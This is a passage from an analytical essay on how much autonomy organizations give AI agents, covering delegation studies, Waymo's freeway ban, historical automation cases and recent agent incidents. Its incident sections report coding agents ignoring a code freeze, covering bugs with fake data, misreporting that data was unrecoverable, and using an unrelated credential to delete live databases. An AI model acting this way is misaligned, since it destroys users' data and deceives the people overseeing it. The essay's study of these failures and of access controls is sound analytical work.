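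A 50% success rate is sometimes enough, though, as when a developer can test the result and discard a failed attempt. There probably was an overhang for this kind of work in early 2026, but the study offers little evidence of one for unsupervised changes to live systems. Both sides of the comparison have also changed since February, as stronger models have come out and Claude Code has made automatic approval the default on several plans.

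### How much people delegate

In coding, people already leave most of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to around ten actions. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%, so agents were also working closer to live systems.

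People who knew more about the task delegated more. An expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Success was verified by hard evidence, such as a passing test, in 28–33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise and 15% of sessions by novices. Many successes leave no such evidence, so the remaining sessions were not all failures. These results fit the view that competent users can safely hand over more, but their knowledge may be what makes it safe. If so, a company that removes the expert shouldn't expect the same results. The study can't settle this because it excludes sessions that ran without a person present.

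Delegation looks much narrower outside software. Anthropic's February study found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, and that no other field had more than a few percent. The study also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people. Most organizations therefore seem far from delegating broadly to agents, although one vendor's traffic can't show how many use no agents at all.

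A retailer that abandons a pilot may have learned that the agent couldn't do the job, so low use is not in itself a mistake. Software is also unusually easy to test. Law, medicine and finance have good reason to move more slowly, because checking an agent's work in those fields can take as much expertise as doing it. Supporters of this view need an example of people still restricting a machine that has a long, good record.

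### Waymo's record and its freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the obvious candidate for an agent given autonomy too slowly. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It calculates a 95% reduction for crashes causing serious injury or death.

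Outside researchers have found much the same for injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer of all crashes that a person would normally report to the police. That second reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

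If these figures are right, every million miles driven by people rather than by Waymo's cars leads to about three more injury crashes, so delay injures people even though nobody can identify them. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" with many deaths. Smart Cities Dive reported that he wants regulators to judge the cars on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video".

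Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes millions of miles because serious crashes are rare. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in these areas, so by the rule of three, even a car that never had one would need to drive about 14 million miles to show that it was safer. Waymo has driven many times that distance.

Yet California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. Waymo had begun offering freeway rides to the public a year earlier. Its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times on two days in April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May, worked on the problem and began to restore them on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

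On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's autonomous cars from state freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) also reports Waymo's response that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, though Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that it kept testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably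 detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

The ban resembles the overreaction Adkins warned about in that there was a viral video and nobody was hurt, but nobody can tell from Waymo's long record whether the ban will cause more injuries than it prevents. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and its human figures exclude freeways. It also counts crashes, so a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone doesn't affect the result. Waymo itself says the comparison doesn't establish whether a car is safe enough to release, which it decides beforehand on other evidence.

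The department had better reasons than one video. The same kind of error had recurred after a recall and a fix, and three cars made it at the same place on the same day, as one would expect of cars running the same software. The department restricted only freeway driving and let Waymo keep its permission to drive on surface streets, which matched each permission to the evidence for it. Keeping the cars off surface streets until they could handle every freeway would have been an example of giving autonomy too slowly.

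### How both errors can be common

Excess caution may be the more common error without being the more harmful one. In a hypothetical group of 100 retailers, 90 keep a clerk checking refunds when a spending cap would do, and each wastes about $14,000 a year. The other ten give the agent an account with no cap, and each has a 10% chance per year of losing $1 million. The 90 cautious retailers waste $1.26 million a year in total, while the other ten have combined expected losses of $1 million. If the yearly risk were 15% instead, the ten retailers' expected losses would be $1.5 million, more than the other 90 waste.

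In this example the ninety would dominate statistics on average use, and the ten would account for nearly all the incident reports. People who study only one kind of evidence could easily conclude that the other side is worrying about the wrong thing. Anthropic warns that its reassuring averages can hide a few deployments that combine high risk with high autonomy.

An organization can give an agent too much autonomy and too little at the same time, because it decides what the agent can access separately from which actions need approval. A developer might have to approve every edit to a test file while the agent holds a password to the live customer database. Removing the prompts for test files and taking away the password would correct both mistakes. Anthropic found signs of a similar mismatch among its customers, who seemed to check most closely the work that needs it least. People appeared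 to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex work isn't always dangerous, though, and approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

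## What earlier automation shows about demonstrations and delegation

If impressive demonstrations cause early handovers, organizations should tend to grant wide autonomy soon after seeing one, and most early grants of autonomy should follow one. Some cases in the history of automation fit neither expectation. In each of the five cases below, someone had to decide how far to trust a machine and on what evidence, though none involves a modern AI agent.

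### Elevators after Otis's falling platform

Elisha Otis, a factory engineer from Yonkers, New York, invented a brake that stopped a hoist from falling if its rope broke. He sold his first elevator in 1853, but at the end of that year the business had $122.71, two oil cans and a secondhand lathe, according to the New England Historical Society. In 1854 he demonstrated the brake at the Crystal Palace exhibition in New York. According to IEEE REACH's *The Electric Elevator* (2019), he stood on the platform as it rose four stories and then had the rope cut, and the platform did not fall to the ground.

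This was better evidence than most demonstrations provide because Otis showed what happened when a part failed. A vendor of refund agents could do the same by cutting off the order database halfway through a payment, but few would choose to. Otis also repeated the test. Elevator World's *Elisha Otis' "Improved Elevator"*, which examines the standard story, describes him riding up and down and cutting the rope from time to time.

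Historians disagree about how much attention Elisha Otis got. American Heritage's *All Safe, Gentlemen, All Safe!* (2025) calls the hoist one of the exhibition's most popular machines, while Elevator World's *Elisha Otis at Crystal Palace, Part 2* counts one newspaper article and three pieces in technical journals as the immediate response. Sales improved afterward, with orders for about three dozen freight platforms over the next two years, and the company installed its first passenger elevator in 1857.

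But attendants went on running elevators for generations. The brake protected riders from a broken rope, but it did not do the attendant's work, such as stopping the car level with the floor. A passenger who misjudged the gap between car and floor could fall. Gizmodo reports that manufacturers added safety bumpers and automatic stopping before they removed the attendant. Even then, some riders walked in, saw nobody at the controls, and walked out to look for the attendant.

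In 1945, 91 years after the Crystal Palace demonstration, New York's elevator operators went on strike. According to Gizmodo, the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes. *The Strike That Automated Passenger Lifts*, a trade blog post, says manufacturers then worked on elevators that could run without operators, and that an emergency stop button, a telephone and a recorded voice eased the change. The strike had made it more expensive to depend on operators, which fits the view that money drives the handover. The riders who walked out of operatorless elevators fit the view that people hand over control too slowly, but without accident rates for both kinds of elevator, nobody can say how much of the delay was excessive.

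### Watson at MD Anderson

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two former champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Sixteen months later the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed its first contract with IBM for the Oncology Expert Advisor. According to *CIO*, the plan was to use Watson to help community oncologists provide the same level of care as MD Anderson's own doctors. The quiz win was a real achievement, but it was weak evidence that Watson could do this, because a quiz host knows the right answer to every clue, whereas doctors may wait years to learn whether a treatment was the best one.

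MD Anderson spent a lot of money on IBM Watson but gave it very little autonomy. Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) describes a tool that would gather data about a patient to help the treating oncologist make a better decision. So even in the plan, Watson would read records and make suggestions, and a doctor would decide.

By the end of August 2016, MD Anderson had paid IBM and the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers more than $62 million, according to Fierce Biotech. But University of Texas auditors found that the system was not in clinical use and that nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. The hospital and IBM had extended their contract 12 times, and they acknowledged in it that the system "is not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

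The Becker's Hospital Review article *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* lists some of the obstacles. The project began with leukemia and later turned to lung cancer, and an IBM manager said the change happened because the project was in an "evaluation phase". The hospital also replaced its medical records system during the project, and the tool did not work with the new one.

The auditors were reviewing procurement, so their findings concern how the hospital bought Watson more than how good its advice was. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that MD Anderson skirted the university system's purchasing rules. Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson* quotes the auditors' finding that the project did not go through the usual approval for information technology. The hospital's controls on spending failed, but its limits on treating patients held, so the purchase should not be counted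 as a handover. The fame of the quiz win may well have helped to sell the project, though the only evidence here is the timing.

IBM sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, to hospitals elsewhere. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that a South Korean cancer specialist who had used it said it was in its "toddler stage". The hospitals appear to have adopted it early, but this system, too, made recommendations to doctors.

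### Uber's test cars in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One Uber employee was in the car. Until the previous autumn, Uber had used two, one ready to take over the driving and the other noting events on a laptop. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash and the staffing change in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

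Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for one person to take, and that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the same two drivers could now log twice as many miles. *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, Matousek's summary of *New York Times* reporting, says some employees warned managers that a lone operator would find it harder to stay alert. Uber replied that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not for safety. The NTSB agreed with the employees, concluding that a second operator could have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver to watch the road. It also found that the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

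Uber had also removed or weakened the automatic protections. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. It would then brake hard only if this could prevent the crash altogether, not just to reduce the impact.

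| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the software discards her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes an emergency and starts the one-second hold |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from her phone |
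| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the car starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The one-second hold probably made less difference than the other choices. The software also limited how sharply the car could increase its braking, and a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that braking at once, within that limit, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to the low or middle 30s. In Volvo's simulations, its own braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

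The operator was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause. It said the contributing causes were Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. In the reviews it did over about eleven months, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

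One problem with complacency as an explanation is that it should be strongest when a machine almost never fails. Matousek reports that Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per human intervention, when Waymo was reporting more than 5,500 miles in California. The Tempe test loop was 11.2 miles long, so if Uber's figure held there, operators were taking over about once a lap, which should have kept them somewhat alert. Uber also already had this poor record when it cut supervision, so by the definition used for agents, the grant of autonomy was premature even before anyone was hurt.

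After becoming Uber's chief executive in August 2017, Dara Khosrowshahi considered closing the self-driving unit, according to press reports. The unit's leaders planned to take him for a demonstration ride in about April 2018, but it never took place. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents, reported in 2018 that staff called it "Dara's ride". In November 2017, a product document allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration planned for the end of the year. Two days later, engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's emergency maneuvers. They said sudden braking or swerving could endanger other drivers. One employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother.

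The evidence that Uber was preparing a ride is fairly strong, since the *Times* and Business Insider both reported it. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, adds that Khosrowshahi cancelled an April visit to Phoenix, a change Uber said had nothing to do with the crash. It is much harder to establish whether the planned ride made the cars less safe. The NTSB's statement of probable cause mentions neither a ride nor a deadline, and Uber told NTSB investigators that the hold on braking was there because of false alarms. Uber moved to a single operator in September and October, so the November document cannot have caused that change. Uber's wish to launch a commercial service is a more likely cause, since the *Times* dated the push for one to around October. Some of the unit's staff also had bonuses for reaching milestones quickly.

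If the ride did play a part, it did so through incentives, before anyone had watched it. Uber's managers would have felt pressure in the period before the demonstration, whereas Tesla's 2016 video could mislead viewers only after its release. Showing Khosrowshahi a log of ordinary failures before the ride might have eased the pressure on Uber's managers.

Robbie Miller, a manager in the program, raised safety concerns with executives five days before Herzberg died, according to Fortune (2018). When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and dropped the one-second hold. It also changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, so the technical conflict had been solvable all along. By the time of the NTSB's report, the cars were driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

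### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Officials presumably saw some demonstration before the state spent $47 million, but there was no famous one like those at the Crystal Palace or on *Jeopardy!*.

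The state's need for money is easier to document. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 after the recession, according to the University of Michigan (2024). The following year, state auditors estimated that mistakes and fraud had cost $260 million, Michigan Public (2011) reported. In 2015 officials were still defending MiDAS as a system that saved money and rooted out fraud. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that it had replaced human adjudicators.

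MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the finding of fraud was wrong in 93% of the flagged cases that the state later reviewed. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applies to fraud findings made by the computer, not to all benefit claims. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) counts at least 20,000 people wrongly accused. At an error rate of 93%, 20,000 wrong findings would come from about 21,500 reviewed cases, fewer than half of those flagged. Open Minds also cites a separate figure of 92%, based on the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with fraud upheld. That figure is weaker than the 93% because people who appeal are not a random sample.

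A fault in importing data seems to have caused many of the errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records showing that the system often accused people without all the information it needed. A clerk opening the same files might have noticed the missing information, but without that check, the fault could produce wrong findings for nearly two years.

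The appeals the agency received all that time were evidence against MiDAS. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). The agency did not say until that autumn that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. State auditors later found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give many of the accused proper notice, which kept them from appealing in time, so the backlog understated the problem.

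When a refund agent pays the wrong person, the manager and the company both lose something. In Michigan, by contrast, a wrong finding could bring the state money through fines. FOX 17 (2016) found innocent people with fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The people affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement. An agency that could gain from its own errors has little financial reason to look for them, however modest the sales presentation was.

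### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

For decades, aviation regulators have relied on service records to extend how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from the nearest suitable airport, measured in minutes of flight on one engine. The rules are called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". Pilots fly these aircraft, so this isn't a case of automation, but like the retailer with its refund agent, regulators had to decide how much to rely on a machine that occasionally fails where failure is dangerous.

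The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) recounts that in 1936 an airline flying an aircraft with two piston engines had to show that usable landing fields existed at least every 100 miles along the route. A limit of 60 minutes followed in 1953. In the 1980s manufacturers introduced much more reliable twin-engine aircraft, and the FAA began to let airlines exceed that limit. The table lists these steps alongside the engine shutdown rates in the later federal rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces.

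| Year of the step | Farthest from an airport | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours under the later rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05, then 0.02 once airlines have made the required fixes |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 0.02 |
| 2007 | Beyond 180 minutes, mostly in specified regions | 0.01 |

According to the FAA, approval based on service experience requires the world's fleet of that aircraft and engine to first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours. An engine that just met the standard of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would have shut down about 12 times by then. Twelve shutdowns are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 0.078, so the threshold rules out an engine that is far worse than the standard but doesn't prove that an engine meets it. The FAA may also accept fewer hours with good enough reason,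 such as experience with the engine on another aircraft.

The allowed rate falls faster than the permitted distance grows. After one engine stops, the chance that the other also stops before landing is roughly

rate per hour × hours to the airport

At 0.05 failures per 1,000 hours and two hours from an airport, the chance that the second engine fails during a diversion is 1 in 10,000. At 0.02 failures per 1,000 hours and three hours from an airport, it is about 1 in 17,000. The airline allowed to fly farther from an airport therefore runs a smaller risk on each diversion, provided that the engines fail independently. They would not if a mechanic made the same mistake on both.

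Regulators can run such a system because single-engine shutdowns are common enough to count and seldom disastrous. Defense Daily calculates that at a rate of 0.01, a thousand eight-hour twin-engine flights a day would produce roughly one shutdown a week. An organization that wants to widen an agent's permissions in the same way needs a similar event, one that is frequent enough to measure and indicates a risk of more serious failures. Clerks' corrections might serve this purpose if the clerks actually check the agent's work.

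The FAA also plans for the failures it expects. It approves the aircraft and the airline separately, and the airline must train its pilots on where to divert and carry enough fuel to get there. The process also requires a demonstration on a validation flight, which supplements a record of service but does not replace it.

The FAA faced commercial pressure throughout. It writes that it acted in 1985 because the industry wanted to make use of better twin-engine aircraft, and in 2000 at the industry's request. Airlines wanted the savings as much as Uber wanted miles, but only the FAA could grant permission, and it had a numerical standard to hold them to. Whether the FAA moved too slowly is debatable. The 60-minute limit stood for 32 years, and in 1964 the FAA exempted three-engine aircraft but kept the limit for twin-engine ones.

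This is harder to copy with software agents. An engine type stays much the same while it accumulates operating hours, but a vendor may replace the model behind an agent every few months, and it isn't clear how much of the old model's record applies to the new one.

### What five chosen cases can settle

| Case | Striking demonstration | Wide autonomy soon afterwards | Main influence on the timing |
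|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | Yes, in 1854 | No, operators stayed for about 90 years | Missing safety features, riders' distrust, then a strike |
| Watson at MD Anderson | Yes, in 2011 | No, it never reached clinical use | Changing aims and a new records system |
| Uber in Tempe | One in preparation | Less supervision before it took place | Test miles, launch plans and perhaps the ride itself |
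| MiDAS | None well known | Yes, from the start | Debt and the cost of fraud |
| ETOPS | Only as part of approval | No, permission grew in steps | Measured engine shutdowns |

A striking demonstration does not always lead to an early handover, since neither Otis's nor IBM's did. An early handover can also happen without one, as it did with MiDAS, unless MiDAS had an influential demonstration that left no public record. These cases are few and hand-picked, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what always happens.

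The choice of cases matters a great deal for any weaker claim, such as that demonstrations make early handover more likely. Suppose there were 200 automation projects, half of which began with a striking demonstration. If 30 of those 100 led to an early handover, compared with 10 of the other 100, early handover would be three times as common after a demonstration. If the numbers were reversed, it would be a third as common. In both scenarios, some projects would have a striking demonstration but no early handover, and others would have an early handover without a demonstration, so a writer could find cases like Otis and MiDAS in either.

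Investigators wrote about Tempe and Michigan because people had been harmed, so the table omits early handovers that went well. It also uses the word "demonstration" loosely. Otis showed a brake, not an elevator running without an attendant, and Watson answered quiz questions, so one could object that neither audience saw the job it was supposed to hand over. A demonstration of an agent paying refunds is closer to the actual job, so it might have more influence.

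Demonstrations may still make an early handover more likely, even if they don't decide it. Testing this would require a large set of projects, chosen before their outcomes were known, with records of what buyers had seen and measured when they committed. Few industries keep such records, though some governments do for their military technology programs. Even with those records, researchers would have to separate the effect of the demonstration from the effect of the money behind it.

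## How agents in recent incidents came to have their access

Recent incidents with software agents are a closer test than elevators or a television quiz because some of the people involved had already watched the agent do roughly the work that later went wrong. Five questions apply to each incident: what had people seen the agent do, who gave it access, what could it reach, what failed, and which check was missing? Four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 have at least partial answers. A fifth, from October 2026, may not have involved an agent.

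### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service that writes and runs software from plain-language requests, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people building software companies, tried it in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts what he posted as he used it. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours, that the agent partly tested its own work, and that seeing the result go live was a "pure dopamine hit". By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25-a-month plan. He wrote that he wasn't even mad about it and called Replit the most addictive app he had used since he was a child.

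The next day Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and false reports. Then it deleted his database, which according to Fortune held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing on the live system should change, but the agent ran the commands anyway. It also told him he could not get the data back, but he tried the rollback feature and it worked.

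Nothing in Lemkin's posts suggests that he chose to let the agent delete live records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". So Replit's product by default let an agent working on the test side of a project change the live side. The freeze didn't prevent the deletion because it was only an instruction to the agent. Lemkin concluded that users had no way to enforce a freeze, and said that the agent broke another one within seconds on 20 July.

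No barrier separated the development and production databases, and the software did not enforce the freeze. In response, Replit began separating the databases automatically and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the code.

The Stack called "production" a grand word for a pet project that Lemkin had built quickly to try out the tool. It also pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback and that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts. These are fair reasons to think the harm was small, but they don't change the answer about how the agent got its access, since Masad conceded that point.

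### Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and sells by subscription. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarizes the report. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had used Kiro to make some changes and that the agent determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. Employees told the newspaper that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon's leadership wanted its engineers to use Kiro, had set a goal of 80% weekly use, and was tracking adoption closely.

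In a published reply, Amazon said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the claim of a second event entirely false. It attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls", a problem that "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". In a comment that Engadget quotes, the company added that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

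Despite their tone, the two accounts disagree mostly about which fact to call the cause, Kiro's deletion of the environment or the permissions that allowed it. Amazon does not deny the deletion in its reply, and an agent can delete an environment only if somebody's permissions allow it. Amazon sells Kiro and would rather blame the permissions, while employees who dislike the usage goal might rather blame Kiro.

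Amazon also doesn't say whether anyone approved the deletion. According to the company, Kiro requests authorization by default before it takes any action. So either someone approved the deletion without paying enough attention, like the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or someone had already removed the prompt.

The missing check is easier to identify because Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access. Nothing published describes what the engineers had seen Kiro do before December. Neither account connects the 80% goal to this employee's permissions, though the goal makes commercial pressure a plausible cause.

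### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, studies whether AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent advertised on its website as clearing your inbox and managing your calendar. As *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes, she first tried the agent on a small "toy" email list, telling it to check with her before acting. She then let it work on her whole inbox, where it started deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. She called it a "rookie mistake".

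According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction to seek her approval during context compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session gets long, the software around the model condenses the earlier part into a summary. The model can no longer access anything the summary omits. The small list had been too short to require compaction.

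Yue had run a pilot, required approval and widened the agent's access only after the pilot went well, which is most of what a careful adopter would do. But a thousand clean runs on a short list would not have shown how the agent behaved after compaction. The retailer could make the same mistake if it tested its refund agent on 500 closed tickets one at a time and then had it work through a day's queue in a single session.

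The approval requirement was also weaker than it looked, because it was only a sentence in the agent's working text. The agent could still delete mail if that sentence was lost. If Yue had connected it through an account that could label messages but not delete them, losing the sentence would have done little harm. She also had no way to stop the agent remotely.

Accounts differ on how much she lost. A speaker whom Ahmed quotes said the agent deleted her entire inbox, but according to the AI Incident Database, it tried to delete emails.

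### PocketOS, April 2026

Press reports of this incident contradict each other on basic facts. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly says that Anthropic operates the coding tool Cursor. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the incident to Friday, 25 April, although 25 April was a Saturday. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives 24 April. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code. The founder's account is the best source on how the agent got its access, although he had reasons to blame his suppliers.

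Jer Crane founded PocketOS, whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental companies. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's data from the servers of its hosting company, Railway. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when a credential didn't match. It looked for another, found an access token in a file unrelated to the job, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

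Somebody at PocketOS had made the token to manage customers' web addresses, and Crane says the company did not know it could also be used to delete data. By his account, nobody decided to give the agent production access. The company let the agent read the project's files, and one of them contained the token, which could be used to destroy the database. Of the four grants that make up autonomy, PocketOS knowingly made the first, permission to read. The second came with it, because an agent that can read a credential can do whatever that credential allows.

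Either a token limited to web addresses or a delay before deletion would have prevented the loss. Railway admitted, in a statement quoted by the technology news site Tom's Hardware, that a deletion command sent by a program took effect immediately, "with no way to undo it". Deletions made by hand on Railway's dashboard already had a waiting period. Railway recovered the data within days and now delays all deletions by 48 hours, according to daily.dev.

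HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane's complaint that "both safeguards failed simultaneously", meaning Cursor's built-in rules and his project's own rules. Both were text that the same model read and was supposed to follow, so one was unlikely to hold when the other failed.

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had decided on the deletion by itself and should have asked first. A model generates such text when questioned afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Replit's agent stated just as definitely that Lemkin's data could not be restored, which turned out to be false.

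### The Swedish television edit, October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the material. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but did not know of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

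The more dramatic version of the story spread quickly. A day later, Tom's Hardware blamed an agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, although the article itself reported that TV4's investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" and not AI. The article's only account of what the agent was doing on the server was a guess that it managed files. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) gives both versions. By 19 October, the trade magazine TVBEurope had published *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026).

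The loss is well confirmed. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November into 2027, the raw footage survived, and TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, said that the real problem was a backup that didn't work. The claim that an agent played a part comes only from anonymous sources in one newspaper, and the only published investigation found that no AI was involved. TV4's denial isn't conclusive, because the company has a reputation to protect and did not run the server. A list of agent failures compiled from that week's headlines would probably have included the case, but the current evidence is too weak to cite it as an example of an agent with too much access.

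### Whether these are ordinary access-control failures

Amazon's defense of Kiro also applies to other incidents. Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its present task needs, was not followed in three of the four confirmed incidents. Replit's agent needed only the test database, PocketOS's agent needed only the staging system, and Amazon says its employee's permissions were too broad. Security staff were dealing with forgotten tokens and overly broad roles long before there were agents, and the remedies were familiar too. Separate databases, peer review and delayed deletion would all have helped against a careless employee, and none required a more reliable model.

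Yue's case fits less well. An agent meant to clear an inbox needs some power to remove mail, so its access was roughly right for the job. She lacked an approval step outside the model's working text, and Lemkin's code freeze had the same weakness.

For the other three, the claim is right about what would have prevented the loss. But "it could happen with any tool" is a statement about what is possible and says nothing about how often it happens. Suppose a token that can delete the live database sits in a project file. Let n be the number of times a year that somebody working on the project runs into a login error, and h the chance that they respond by finding the token and deleting something with it. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is

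1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If a few developers run into 200 errors a year, and one time in 100,000 somebody reacts that badly, the chance of such a reaction in a year is 0.2%. If an agent runs into 2,000 errors a year because it does far more work, and reacts that badly one time in 10,000, the chance is 18%. These figures are invented, and a careful agent might react badly to a smaller share of errors than a tired developer. They show how a token that is a tolerable risk when only people use it can become a serious one when an agent joins them, even though nobody has changed the token's permissions. Deleting the token would protect the company in both cases, which is why the access-control diagnosis is useful.

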